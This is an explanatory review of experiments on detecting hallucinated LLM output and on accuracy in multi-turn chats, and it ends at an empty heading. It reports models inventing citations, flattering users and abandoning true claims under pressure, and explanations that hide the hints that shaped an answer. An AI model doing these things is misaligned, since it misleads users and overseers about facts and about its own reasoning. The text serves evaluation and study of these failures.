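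Her question will often differ from the benchmark's in ways that affect how well the model does. The benchmark deliberately uses questions that only an expert could answer, so the model will probably do better on common knowledge. It may do worse without the benchmark's instruction to abstain when unsure. The subject matters too, since models from three different companies led in the six fields at launch. Format may also matter. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) notes that existing benchmarks test short and long answers separately, and proposes asking a model five short questions one by one and then all together to see whether its answers stay the same. A score for short answers from memory also doesn't measure how well a model does in long conversations, or how well public chatbots do when they search the web.

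If a false citation is nine times as bad for a lawyer as a correct one is good, she needs more than 90% confidence, so 87% isn't enough. With that penalty, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 per 100 questions, while Gemini 4 Carbon, if it got 50 right, would score about 31. For someone who only wants leads to look up, Fable would be the better choice. The comparison may be unfair to Fable, though, because it might have abstained more often if its prompt had stated the ninefold penalty.

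Even a well-matched score is an average over many answers. Suppose a model gets 87 of 100 questions right by answering 80 reliably and guessing the other 20, 7 of them correctly. Each guess has a 35% chance of being right, but a user can't tell from the score alone whether the answer she received is a guess.

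## Experiments on detecting false outputs

Detectors are programs that estimate how likely a model's answer, or each claim in it, is to be false. People need them mainly where a machine-checked proof is impossible, as for nearly all questions about history, medicine and law.

Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

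### Agreement between repeated answers

Invented answers often change when someone repeats the question in a new conversation, while facts that a model has learned mostly stay the same. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used this difference to detect false sentences. They had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and then write each passage 20 more times. They asked ChatGPT whether each new version supported each sentence in the original passage. A sentence's risk score was the share of new versions that didn't support it. For example, if 15 of the 20 versions didn't support a sentence about someone's birthplace, it scored 0.75.

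The main measure was average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are false, averaged over stricter and looser settings of the detector. Human annotators had found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences, so flagging sentences at random would have scored 73. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4. On the harder task of finding completely wrong sentences in passages that were otherwise partly accurate, it scored 53.2, against 29.7 for chance. That score rose to 65.3 when Manakul and colleagues replaced the model's 20 versions with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article.

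Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, applies the idea to short answers. The software samples ten answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The software then computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

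$$SE = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here p_k is the share of answers in group k. (The standard version weights the answers by the model's probabilities, but simply counting them works about as well.) Suppose a model gives the year of a court decision as 2009 seven times, 2011 twice and 2014 once. The entropy is

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. Ten answers that each name a different year would have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, while ten identical answers would have an entropy of zero, even if the year is wrong.

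Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with six open models. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats every wording as a different answer. However, the software can group answers incorrectly. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

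Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

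### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy can catch errors that vary between samples, but not errors that the model repeats consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all of 15 samples. On these, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. The low figures follow almost directly from the definition, since identical answers have no entropy. More troubling, on a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. Repeated sampling therefore exposes a smaller share of models' errors as they grow.

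Semantic entropy also performed poorly on a newer model, GPT-5.4. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested it on seven question datasets and got AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62. Across the four models they tested, all the sampled answers fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions with wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

However, the models may not have repeated themselves quite so often. Pawar and colleagues turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped answers with similar lists instead of testing whether the answers entailed each other. Two answers that differ only in a digit can easily end up in the same group. When the team skipped the grouping and computed a related entropy directly from the similarities, GPT-5.4's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.75 on summaries of financial texts and from 0.50 to 0.77 on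 handwritten cheques. Part of the failure therefore came from the grouping. But the alternative is also unreliable, as it scored only 0.47 on the financial summaries with GPT-4.1-mini.

Sampled answers can also disagree without any of them being false. One question was how many people sit on a jury in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers included 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. Consistency across repeated samples is evidence of truth only when the question has one correct answer and the model's errors tend to vary from sample to sample.

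### Signals inside the model

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers for each token, called hidden states. Researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, to predict from these numbers whether a statement is false. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b)$$

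Here h is the hidden state, w contains the weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A linear probe adds almost no computing time, so it can flag a false name while the model is still generating the sentence.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on long answers containing many names, dates and citations. Claude used web search to label each of these items as supported or not, and the probes learned to predict the labels. Some probes also used LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model. The adapters improve detection but can change what the model generates unless training penalises such changes. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model.

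| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers, a topic held out of training | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems, held out of training | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes did as well on the medical answers as on the kind of text they were trained on. A change in length mattered more than a change in topic. In a separate test on a smaller model, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 AUROC lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Probes trained on long answers were less than 0.05 behind when tested on short ones.

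Even the best probes found only about 70% of the false items in long answers at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones. Obeso and colleagues also used probes to stop a model mid-answer and make it abstain. This raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but meaningfully reducing false answers also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports even higher scores, with AUROCs between 0.90 and 1.00 for linear probes on three small models, while methods based on sampling reached at most 0.54. The test questions were new to the probes but came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, which makes the test easier because a probe can learn quirks of a benchmark. For example, Pawar and colleagues found that answer length was the best indicator of an error on one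 reading-comprehension dataset. The correct answers there are short phrases copied from a passage, so a long reply is more likely to be wrong, but length would not help detect errors in a legal memo.

Tests across datasets support this worry. Farquhar and colleagues found that a classifier trained on hidden states did worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, improved on standard probes by adding a few trainable inputs to the model, but their method still transferred poorly to substantially different datasets. Obeso and colleagues' probes may have transferred better because their training text covered many subjects and kinds of question, though no experiment has isolated that cause.

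Stable errors are also difficult for probes to detect. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, probes trained and tested on the same dataset had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on stable errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on varying ones. With a different training dataset, the range for stable errors fell to 0.69 to 0.79. Adding a probe on a second model raised it to 0.79 to 0.88. The second model helps because models tend to make different stable errors, which makes it a fairly independent checker in Reynolds's terms. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

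A probe doesn't need access to the model that wrote the text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that use the hidden states of a separate "observer" model as it processes another model's output. The method can therefore be used with commercial chatbots whose hidden states are secret. It takes more compute than a probe on the original model because the observer has to process the finished text. Since these probes work without the original model's hidden states, it is doubtful that probes mainly detect a model's private uncertainty about its own answer. They may depend more on what the observer has learned about the subject. Consistent with this, Obeso and colleagues found that probes on larger models worked better and that every probe did worse on text from larger models.

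*Grounding Probes* also warns that its training and test labels followed the same annotation rules. A high score may therefore mean that a probe has learned the annotators' conventions rather than how to tell whether a claim has support. The same concern applies to Obeso and colleagues' tests on long answers, where Claude supplied both the training and test labels.

Obeso and colleagues describe work by Javier Ferrando, Jack Lindsey and others, who found directions in a model's hidden states that correspond to whether it recognises a name. These directions affect whether the model answers a question or declines. But a model can recognise a name without having learned the fact in question. For example, a model could recognise China Southern Airlines, a real and well-known company, but have no record of any lawsuit called *Varghese*. These directions might then lead it to answer when it should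 abstain.

A probe provides evidence about the reliability of the process that produced an output. A reliabilist can use the probe's score if someone has tested the probe on similar text. An internalist gets little from it, because a reader who sees a high score still can't examine, or explain to anyone else, why she should doubt the claim.

### Confidence in words and numbers

The simplest detector is to ask the model how sure it is. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, had GPT-4o answer 200 questions from each of three datasets and give a percentage with each answer. Without any supporting material, its average confidence was nearly the same every time:

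| Questions | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 92% | 94% |
| Science | 93% | 73% |
| Mathematics word problems | 92% | 24% |

A stated confidence of 92% would have been a good guide for users on trivia but badly misleading on mathematics. When the prompt included a correct explanation of the mathematics problem, confidence rose to 99% and accuracy to 97%. A misleading explanation lowered accuracy to 17%, but confidence only to 88%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models solve such problems easily, so the table is better evidence of how stated confidence can fail than of how often it fails now.

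*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including summaries, code and the use of software tools, with recent open models from the Llama and Qwen families. Stated confidence worked much better for some tasks and models than for others. More access to a model's internals raised the best achievable score but didn't reliably improve detection.

Calibration and AUROC measure different things. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in every correct answer and 90% in every false one. Its AUROC is 1, because the false answers always rank lower, but its percentages are far too high if half of its answers are false. A model that states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated on average, but its percentages don't help identify the false ones.

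In a related method, researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "True" as the score. Tan and colleagues compared this method with semantic entropy on four models and two datasets. On stable errors, it had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.75 and did better than semantic entropy in seven of the eight comparisons, but on errors that varied it did worse in all eight. Like a probe's score, a confidence score is a useful measure of reliability only after someone has compared it with the facts on similar questions.

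### Whether a confidence score measures belief

Researchers often describe these scores as measuring what a model believes or how sure it is. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, take the success of semantic entropy to suggest that models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier work argued. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, doubt that the methods justify such language. They consider it plausible that models have credences (degrees of belief), but find the evidence inconclusive. Even if models do have credences, the usual methods may not measure them.

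They object to stated confidence because sampling produces the number. A model that gives 75% might give 90% on the next attempt, and nothing guarantees that either figure matches an underlying credence. Repeating the question many times might average out the chance variation, but the spread of answers depends on settings that the user chooses. For example, the year of the court decision had an entropy of 0.80 nats. If each year is a single token, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, then at a temperature of 0.5 the probabilities become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The entropy falls to 0.35 nats, so the model looks much surer even though nothing it learned has changed.

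Keeling and Street suggest sampling at a temperature of 1 without excluding any tokens, because this preserves the probabilities that training produced. But they see no explanation for why the spread of answers should then reflect a degree of belief. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, so some of the errors they classified as stable might have varied at 1.

The probability of the token "True" has a different problem, since it is assigned to a piece of text rather than to the claim the text expresses. Probes are also inconclusive because, as Keeling and Street point out, one could predict the truth of statements from a system's desires if those desires happened to correlate with the facts.

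For someone checking a citation, much of this dispute makes no practical difference. People rely on a smoke alarm because it tends to sound when there is a fire, even though it has no beliefs about fires. Keeling and Street accept that calibrated estimates can be useful in this way without reflecting credences. The dispute matters more to developers who want a model to be honest about its uncertainty, because a model could produce well-calibrated percentages just by imitating a careful person.

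### Searching for evidence claim by claim

Checking a claim against a source tests whether the source supports it, regardless of the model's internal state. Two widely used systems, FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024), break a text into single claims, retrieve evidence for each one and have a model judge whether the evidence supports it. The sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains at least three claims. If the year were wrong, a check of the whole sentence might reject it without identifying the error, while checking each claim separately would show that the year was wrong. This method can require a lot of computation. According to Obeso and colleagues, one sentence can yield tens of claims, each of which may need several searches and model calls.

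To assess the quality of their own labels, Obeso and colleagues tested Claude 4 Sonnet with web search on 100 paraphrased Wikipedia passages into which they had inserted 904 errors. Claude found 729 of the errors (80.6%) but also flagged 15.8% of the items the team hadn't changed. In a separate check, a human annotator who searched the web agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 items. Claude 4 Sonnet dates from 2025, and a newer model with better search may do better.

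Obeso and colleagues also counted an item as hallucinated when Claude reported that it had too little information to decide. This cautious rule suits a lawyer, who shouldn't cite a decision nobody can find, but not a local historian, since many true facts about a village aren't online. A fair comparison of two checkers has to use the same rule for missing evidence.

Retrieved evidence may also be wrong. According to Alansari and Luqman, detectors that retrieve evidence are extremely sensitive to its quality. When a photograph of Shirley Slade was misidentified, for example, the error came from web pages. A checker that retrieved the same pages would have confirmed the false answer and linked to them as support. Unlike with a probe, however, a reader can open those links and judge the evidence for herself, which is what an internalist wants.

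### Checking a citation by machine

A program can check a court citation in two stages. It first looks up the volume and page in a database of law reports, where the citation of *Varghese* would have failed. It then searches the decision for any words the output quotes from it, which would have exposed the false quotations in the *Varghese* opinion. Both stages match text against the database, so their reliability depends on how complete the database is.

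Determining whether the decision supports the claim is harder. A model has to compare the claim with the relevant passage and judge whether one follows from the other, so this stage has the same weaknesses as claim-by-claim checking. The passage might, for example, summarise the losing side's argument or come from a dissenting judge. Clark and colleagues also list outdated and biased selection of citations as known problems. Checking the decision alone also wouldn't reveal that a later court has overruled it.

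Detectors that look for invented names are particularly weak at catching false relations between real things, and Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many errors are of this kind. For example, a sentence may cite a real court decision for something the court never held, so it contains no invented name to detect.

### What a flag is worth

AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, but the value of a flag does. Suppose a report contains 100 claims, 5 of them false, and a detector catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. On average it flags 4 false claims and 9.5 true ones, so the share of its flags that are right is

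$$\frac{5 \times 0.8}{5 \times 0.8 + 95 \times 0.1} = \frac{4}{13.5} \approx 30\%$$

Of the 86.5 claims without a flag, 1 is false, or about 1%. A reader who deleted every flagged claim would remove more than twice as many true claims as false ones. If she checked the flagged claims by hand, she would find most of the errors with 13 or 14 lookups instead of 100.

On a worse report, where 40 of the 100 claims are false, the same detector flags 32 false claims and 6 true ones, so 84% of its flags are right. But 8 of the 62 unflagged claims, or about 13%, are false. As models improve, a larger share of a detector's flags will be false alarms unless the detector improves too, and readers may start to ignore the flags.

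Setting a detector to raise fewer false alarms also makes it catch fewer errors. Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY compared detectors at fixed false-alarm rates from 1% to 15%, so that a company could choose a rate its reviewers could handle. The best detector depended on the rate and the dataset. Raising the rate from 5% to 15% caught many more errors on some datasets but made little difference on financial summaries.

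A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two detectors have the rates in the example and err independently on the report with 5 false claims. If the reader checks only the claims that both flag, she looks up about 4, of which 77% are false, but misses 1.8 errors on average. If she checks every claim that either one flags, she looks up about 23 and misses only 0.2. A lawyer who has to sign the report would prefer the longer list. These figures would be too optimistic for two probes trained on the same labels, since they would tend to miss the same errors. Independence is a more realistic assumption for a probe combined with a search of the law reports.

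## Experiments on accuracy over many turns

A follow-up question leads to a new answer, which may be better or worse than the first, whereas a detector only scores the existing answer. Most experiments on follow-up questions use simulated users or scripted challenges, so that every model is tested on the same conversation.

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks that fit in one message and split them over several. For example, a programmer might want a function that returns the latest date in a list, skips weekends and returns nothing if no date is left. In the one-message version, the model receives all of this at once. In the split version, the simulated user first asks for a function that picks a date from a list, then adds one requirement per turn. By the end, the model has the same information in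 both versions.

The 15 models scored 39% lower on average in the split version of six kinds of task, which included code, database queries and mathematics problems. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) reports that the tests covered more than 200,000 simulated conversations and that the models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models often answered before they had all the requirements, filled the gaps with assumptions and then built on those early answers. Their best attempts got somewhat worse, but the bigger change was that repeated attempts at the same task varied much more.

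Newer models show the same weakness. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) repeated the comparison on 627 tasks with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Splitting the tasks lowered scores by 0.137 to 0.224 on a 0-to-1 scale, depending on the model. These are absolute drops, while the 39% figure is relative to the original score, so they don't show whether the problem has shrunk. Models that did better on the one-message version didn't necessarily lose less when the task was split.

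Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the loss. In finished conversations, they replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model generate its final answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027, so on balance the earlier replies account for a small part of the loss. Some of them probably help, which would hide the damage that others do.

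The team therefore replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the task had clearly hurt the result. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved it. That figure overstates how well the method works, because the team could try about six replies in each conversation and needed only one success. Generating an answer again can also change it by chance, but in a check with one of the models, Qwen3-14B, the edits helped more than regeneration alone.

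In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), retrieving documents improved the answers, but every retrieval method still did worse on average when the question came in pieces. Splitting a question changes what the search finds, even if the pieces add up to the same question.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' follow-up questions instead of artificially split tasks. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 within two follow-ups, and Claude Haiku's fell from 72.3 to 47.3. These drops are weaker evidence that conversation itself lowers accuracy, because the later questions may have been harder.

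### Corrections that leave traces

In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce the term "old-hypothesis contamination" for traces of an interpretation that the user has already ruled out. In their example, a user asks a model to polish a memo for tomorrow's "review", and the model assumes that this means a board meeting. The user then explains that it is an engineering postmortem, a meeting about why a software release failed. The model adds the causes of the failure but keeps the reassuring tone it had chosen for the board.

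The researchers tested two Gemini 2.5 models on writing, planning and coding tasks, presenting the same information in three ways. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed successfully.

| Order of information | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Clarification first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguous request first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

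Putting the ambiguous request before the clarification lowered Pro's score by about 7 points and Flash's by about 10. With that order, the success rate was 24.4% on coding tasks and 69.3% on writing tasks. An early assumption about a program can shape its inputs, data format and order of steps, so changing a few lines won't remove it.

A model's acknowledgement of a correction is weak evidence that it has revised its work. On coding tasks, the models acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of cases but revised their work in only 86.4%. On writing tasks, they acknowledged it in 84.0% of cases and revised their work in 94.3%. Summarizing the conversation can also make a mistaken interpretation persist. Of the summaries that Lin and colleagues examined, 62.5% turned an open question into a settled one.

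These results need repeating with other models and human graders, since Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all the answers, including its own. Lin and colleagues also accept that a general sensitivity to the order of information could explain some of the difference, though the user with the memo gets a worse draft either way.

### When the user disagrees

In early experiments on doubt, researchers simply asked models "Are you sure?" Laban and colleagues reported in 2024 that models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after this question and that accuracy fell by 17% on average, though those models are now several generations old.

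In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (September 2026), Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues tested how models respond to six kinds of disagreement. They had 14 models answer 210 questions that asked for facts, explanations or advice, then challenged each answer with set phrases. Some phrases disputed the answer, ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false", while others attacked the model's evidence, competence or right to give advice. The study produced 32,340 replies.

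The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. But in 85% of replies they apologised, praised the user or otherwise took the user's side. About a third of replies contained an explicit apology, and in 59% of those the models still kept the claim. A user who reads "I apologise" as a retraction will therefore often be wrong.

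A tester has to know whether the first answer was right to tell a justified correction from giving in. About 96% of the first answers to the factual questions were right, so almost every reversal on those questions was a mistake. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether models accept valid corrections. Testing that requires many wrong first answers. *Not One Belief* had many, and bare challenges didn't correct them.

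The differences between models were large. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while DeepSeek 7B, a small older model, did so in 40%. Size and ability did not fully explain the differences, because Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped its claim far more often than some smaller models. When told it was factually wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim more often than it did on average, while DeepSeek 7B did so less often.

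In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to make 16 models give up five plain truths, such as that the Earth isn't flat and that 2 + 2 = 4, without offering evidence against them. In some prompts they appealed to friendship or trust. In others they argued that a model only repeats its training data and so can't know anything, or used the model's earlier concessions against it. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement.

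All eight models in the October 2025 group gave in, typically within three to eight turns. DeepSeek Reasoner declared the Earth flat after the user asked it to be "vulnerable" and take a risk. The eight successors tested in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were harder to persuade, and some resisted the appeals to friendship completely. They gave in to philosophical arguments instead. Usually a model first conceded that its confidence only reflected its training, and later that it therefore couldn't rule out the false claim.

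That doesn't mean current models usually abandon arithmetic under pressure. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it did so even once. If the chance in a single run were 20%, the chance of seeing it at least once in five would be

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

The paper is also inconsistent about whether a run stopped once the model gave in or went on for 20 turns. A model that says the Earth is flat may be playing along, although the team instructed it not to and excluded openly hypothetical answers. Still, the experiment shows that a long enough argument can get a model to agree with a false claim, even when nobody has given it a reason to believe the claim.

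### Unsupported claims in later turns

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that can show whether an invented reference turns up again later in a conversation, unlike the single-question benchmarks described earlier. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model writes follow-up questions based on the replies, for three turns in all. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

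For the first three subjects, a checking program extracts claims with their citations, searches the web and reads the cited source in full where it can, including PDFs. It then checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. For example, one model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the statement that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, but according to the paper, the answers to SimpleQA's questions shouldn't change over time.

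To check the program, two postgraduates spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from answers about research papers. The program agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of judgements about whether the source was right and 87.9% of judgements about whether it supported the claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. The program is therefore accurate enough to detect large differences between models, but its own mistakes could easily produce a gap of two or three points.

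The table gives hallucination rates averaged over the three turns. For coding, the rate is the share of replies that contain at least one nonexistent package, function or similar error, while for the other subjects it is the share of claims that are hallucinated.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
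| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.4-Thinking scored 46.8% without search, compared with 53.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-thinking. GLM-5.2, an open model, scored 74.8% without search, compared with 77.1% for its predecessor, GLM-4.7.

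Search removed most of the bad references but a smaller share of the unsupported claims. On research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share with a source that didn't support the claim fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Many claims remained unsupported partly because the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. On legal questions, search didn't help GPT-5.2-thinking. A lawyer using the model would have been less likely than Schwartz to cite a nonexistent source, but would still have had to read each source.

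A true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, so these rates aren't the share of statements that are false. The questions are also designed to require specialised knowledge. The rates are still the right measure for a reader who wants to rely on the citations.

Hallucinations became more common in later turns on the subjects that required citations. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, and found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. Since most didn't reappear, repeated references can't be the whole explanation. The follow-up questions may also have become more specialised. On programming, the hallucination rate fell over the turns because conversations that began with a whole project narrowed to fixing one function.

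### Asking a model for its reasons

The reasons a model gives for an answer are useful if they describe how it reached that answer. To test whether they do, researchers change something that affects the answer and check whether the reasons mention it.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on multiple-choice questions preceded by examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models picked A more often, even when it was wrong, and justified it with reasons based on the content of the question. Turpin et al. reviewed 426 explanations for these biased answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

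Reasoning models, which generate working text before they answer, do better but still often fail to mention what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working text mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

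In both experiments, the reasons came before the answer. When a user asks "How do you know?", the model gives its reasons after the answer, with even less information to base them on. Another Anthropic paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

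People also misreport why they believed or chose something, but a witness usually has some memory of where she was and what she saw. A model that answers without tools has only the text of the conversation and what it learned in training, and neither includes a record of how it computed the earlier answer. The percentages from these experiments are out of date because companies have since replaced the models, but a plausible explanation still isn't evidence of how an answer arose.

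Cross-examination also tests whether a story stays consistent under pressure. Liars often slip because they have to keep an invented story consistent. In Alnasser's tests, GPT-5.2 almost never dropped a claim, while DeepSeek 7B dropped 40% of them, so whether a model sticks to a claim may depend more on the model than on whether the claim is true.

A chatbot's reason can still be useful if the user treats it as a new claim to check, like the age of Caulfield's Blu-ray player. To find out whether a chatbot searched a legal database, she should look at the application's record of the search, if there is one, instead of asking the chatbot.

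### Evidence, neutral requests, doubt and insistence

New evidence gives a model the best chance of improving its answer, but the old answer can interfere. In a small test, Lin and colleagues told models to discard their earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. The success rate rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the measured traces of the old interpretation disappeared. A user can go further by putting the corrected request into a new conversation, which recreates the one-message condition that worked best in the tests of split tasks. It also helps if the model asks for clarification before it starts. In another small test, models committed to a wrong interpretation 40% of the time when they answered at once, but never when they had to ask first.

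None of these experiments tested Caulfield's recommendation, a neutral request for the evidence on both sides. The closest test was in Alnasser and colleagues, where challenging a model's evidence made models keep their factual claims 4.8 percentage points more often than average. But the wording was hostile ("That's baseless"), and the models had no search tool. Only 12% of all their replies named a source, while 56% offered reasoning. A request for evidence is more promising when the chatbot can search and the user reads what it finds. Judging by the *HalluHard* figures, reading the results is necessary.

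What a user learns from expressing bare doubt depends on whether the model retracts wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose 90% of its answers are right, and "Are you sure?" makes it retract 15% of them whether they are right or wrong. Then a retracted answer still has a 90% chance of having been right. If instead it retracts 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, the chance that a retracted answer was right is

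$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.6} \approx 43\%$$

A retraction from the second model is a good reason to look the answer up. Few users know which kind of model they have, and they can't work it out from a reversal rate alone. Asking the original question again in a new conversation is usually more informative, although it won't reveal an error the model makes every time.

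Insisting on a claim adds no evidence and gives the model more chances to agree. If a chatbot agrees only after the user has argued for ten turns, she has little reason to be more confident than when she started. She can ask the question in a new conversation without mentioning her opinion, and look up any points where the two answers differ.

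## Studies of readers and audits of public chatbots

Experiments with simulated users don't test whether real readers would see that an answer needs a follow-up question. Real readers may not notice that anything is wrong. In a Radboud University study from November 2026, people who knew the subject rated a fluent chatbot that made errors about as highly as a fluent one that was accurate. This casts doubt on one of the methods Magnus describes, in which readers test a source on topics they already know. It doesn't prove that the participants believed the errors, because someone can spot a wrong date and still rate a chatbot highly for helpfulness.

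### What makes a chatbot seem reliable

Many people are wary of what machines tell them because they assume machines lack human intuition and judgement. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that a conversational style weakened this caution, even when the information was, in their words, "ridiculously wrong". Sundar points out that a chatbot's reply seems tailored to the user because it addresses her exact question. When a colleague gives a lawyer a decision that fits her argument perfectly, the fit suggests a careful search, but *Varghese* fitted Schwartz's argument because ChatGPT had generated it in reply to his request.

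*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* presents a questionnaire that measures how reliable a chatbot seems to its users. The ten items come in pairs, one positive and one negative, and cover five qualities: factual accuracy, checkable sources, logical coherence, honest presentation and responsiveness to correction. Users mark their agreement on a five-point scale. The total score ranges from −1 to +1, and a second score shows whether a user's answers to paired items contradict each other.

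The scale's developers tested it on 193 adults with no professional experience of AI, who wrote their own prompts in supervised sessions designed to provoke hallucinations. The average scores were 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for checkable sources and 0.09 for honest presentation, so missing sources and misleading presentation troubled these users more than wrong facts did. But nobody checked the replies, so the participants may have missed errors or doubted correct answers. The developers say that the scale measures perceived reliability and that they haven't yet compared it with any objective measure of hallucination.

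The ratings of the five qualities were also positively correlated (0.42 to 0.72). Chatbots that invent sources may well get facts wrong too, but the correlations could also arise if raters who had a good general impression of a chatbot scored it higher on every quality. Ratings of responsiveness to correction are especially hard to interpret. The developers note that a chatbot may seem responsive because it accommodates the user, so one that gave in to every objection could score well.

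### Warnings and checking tools

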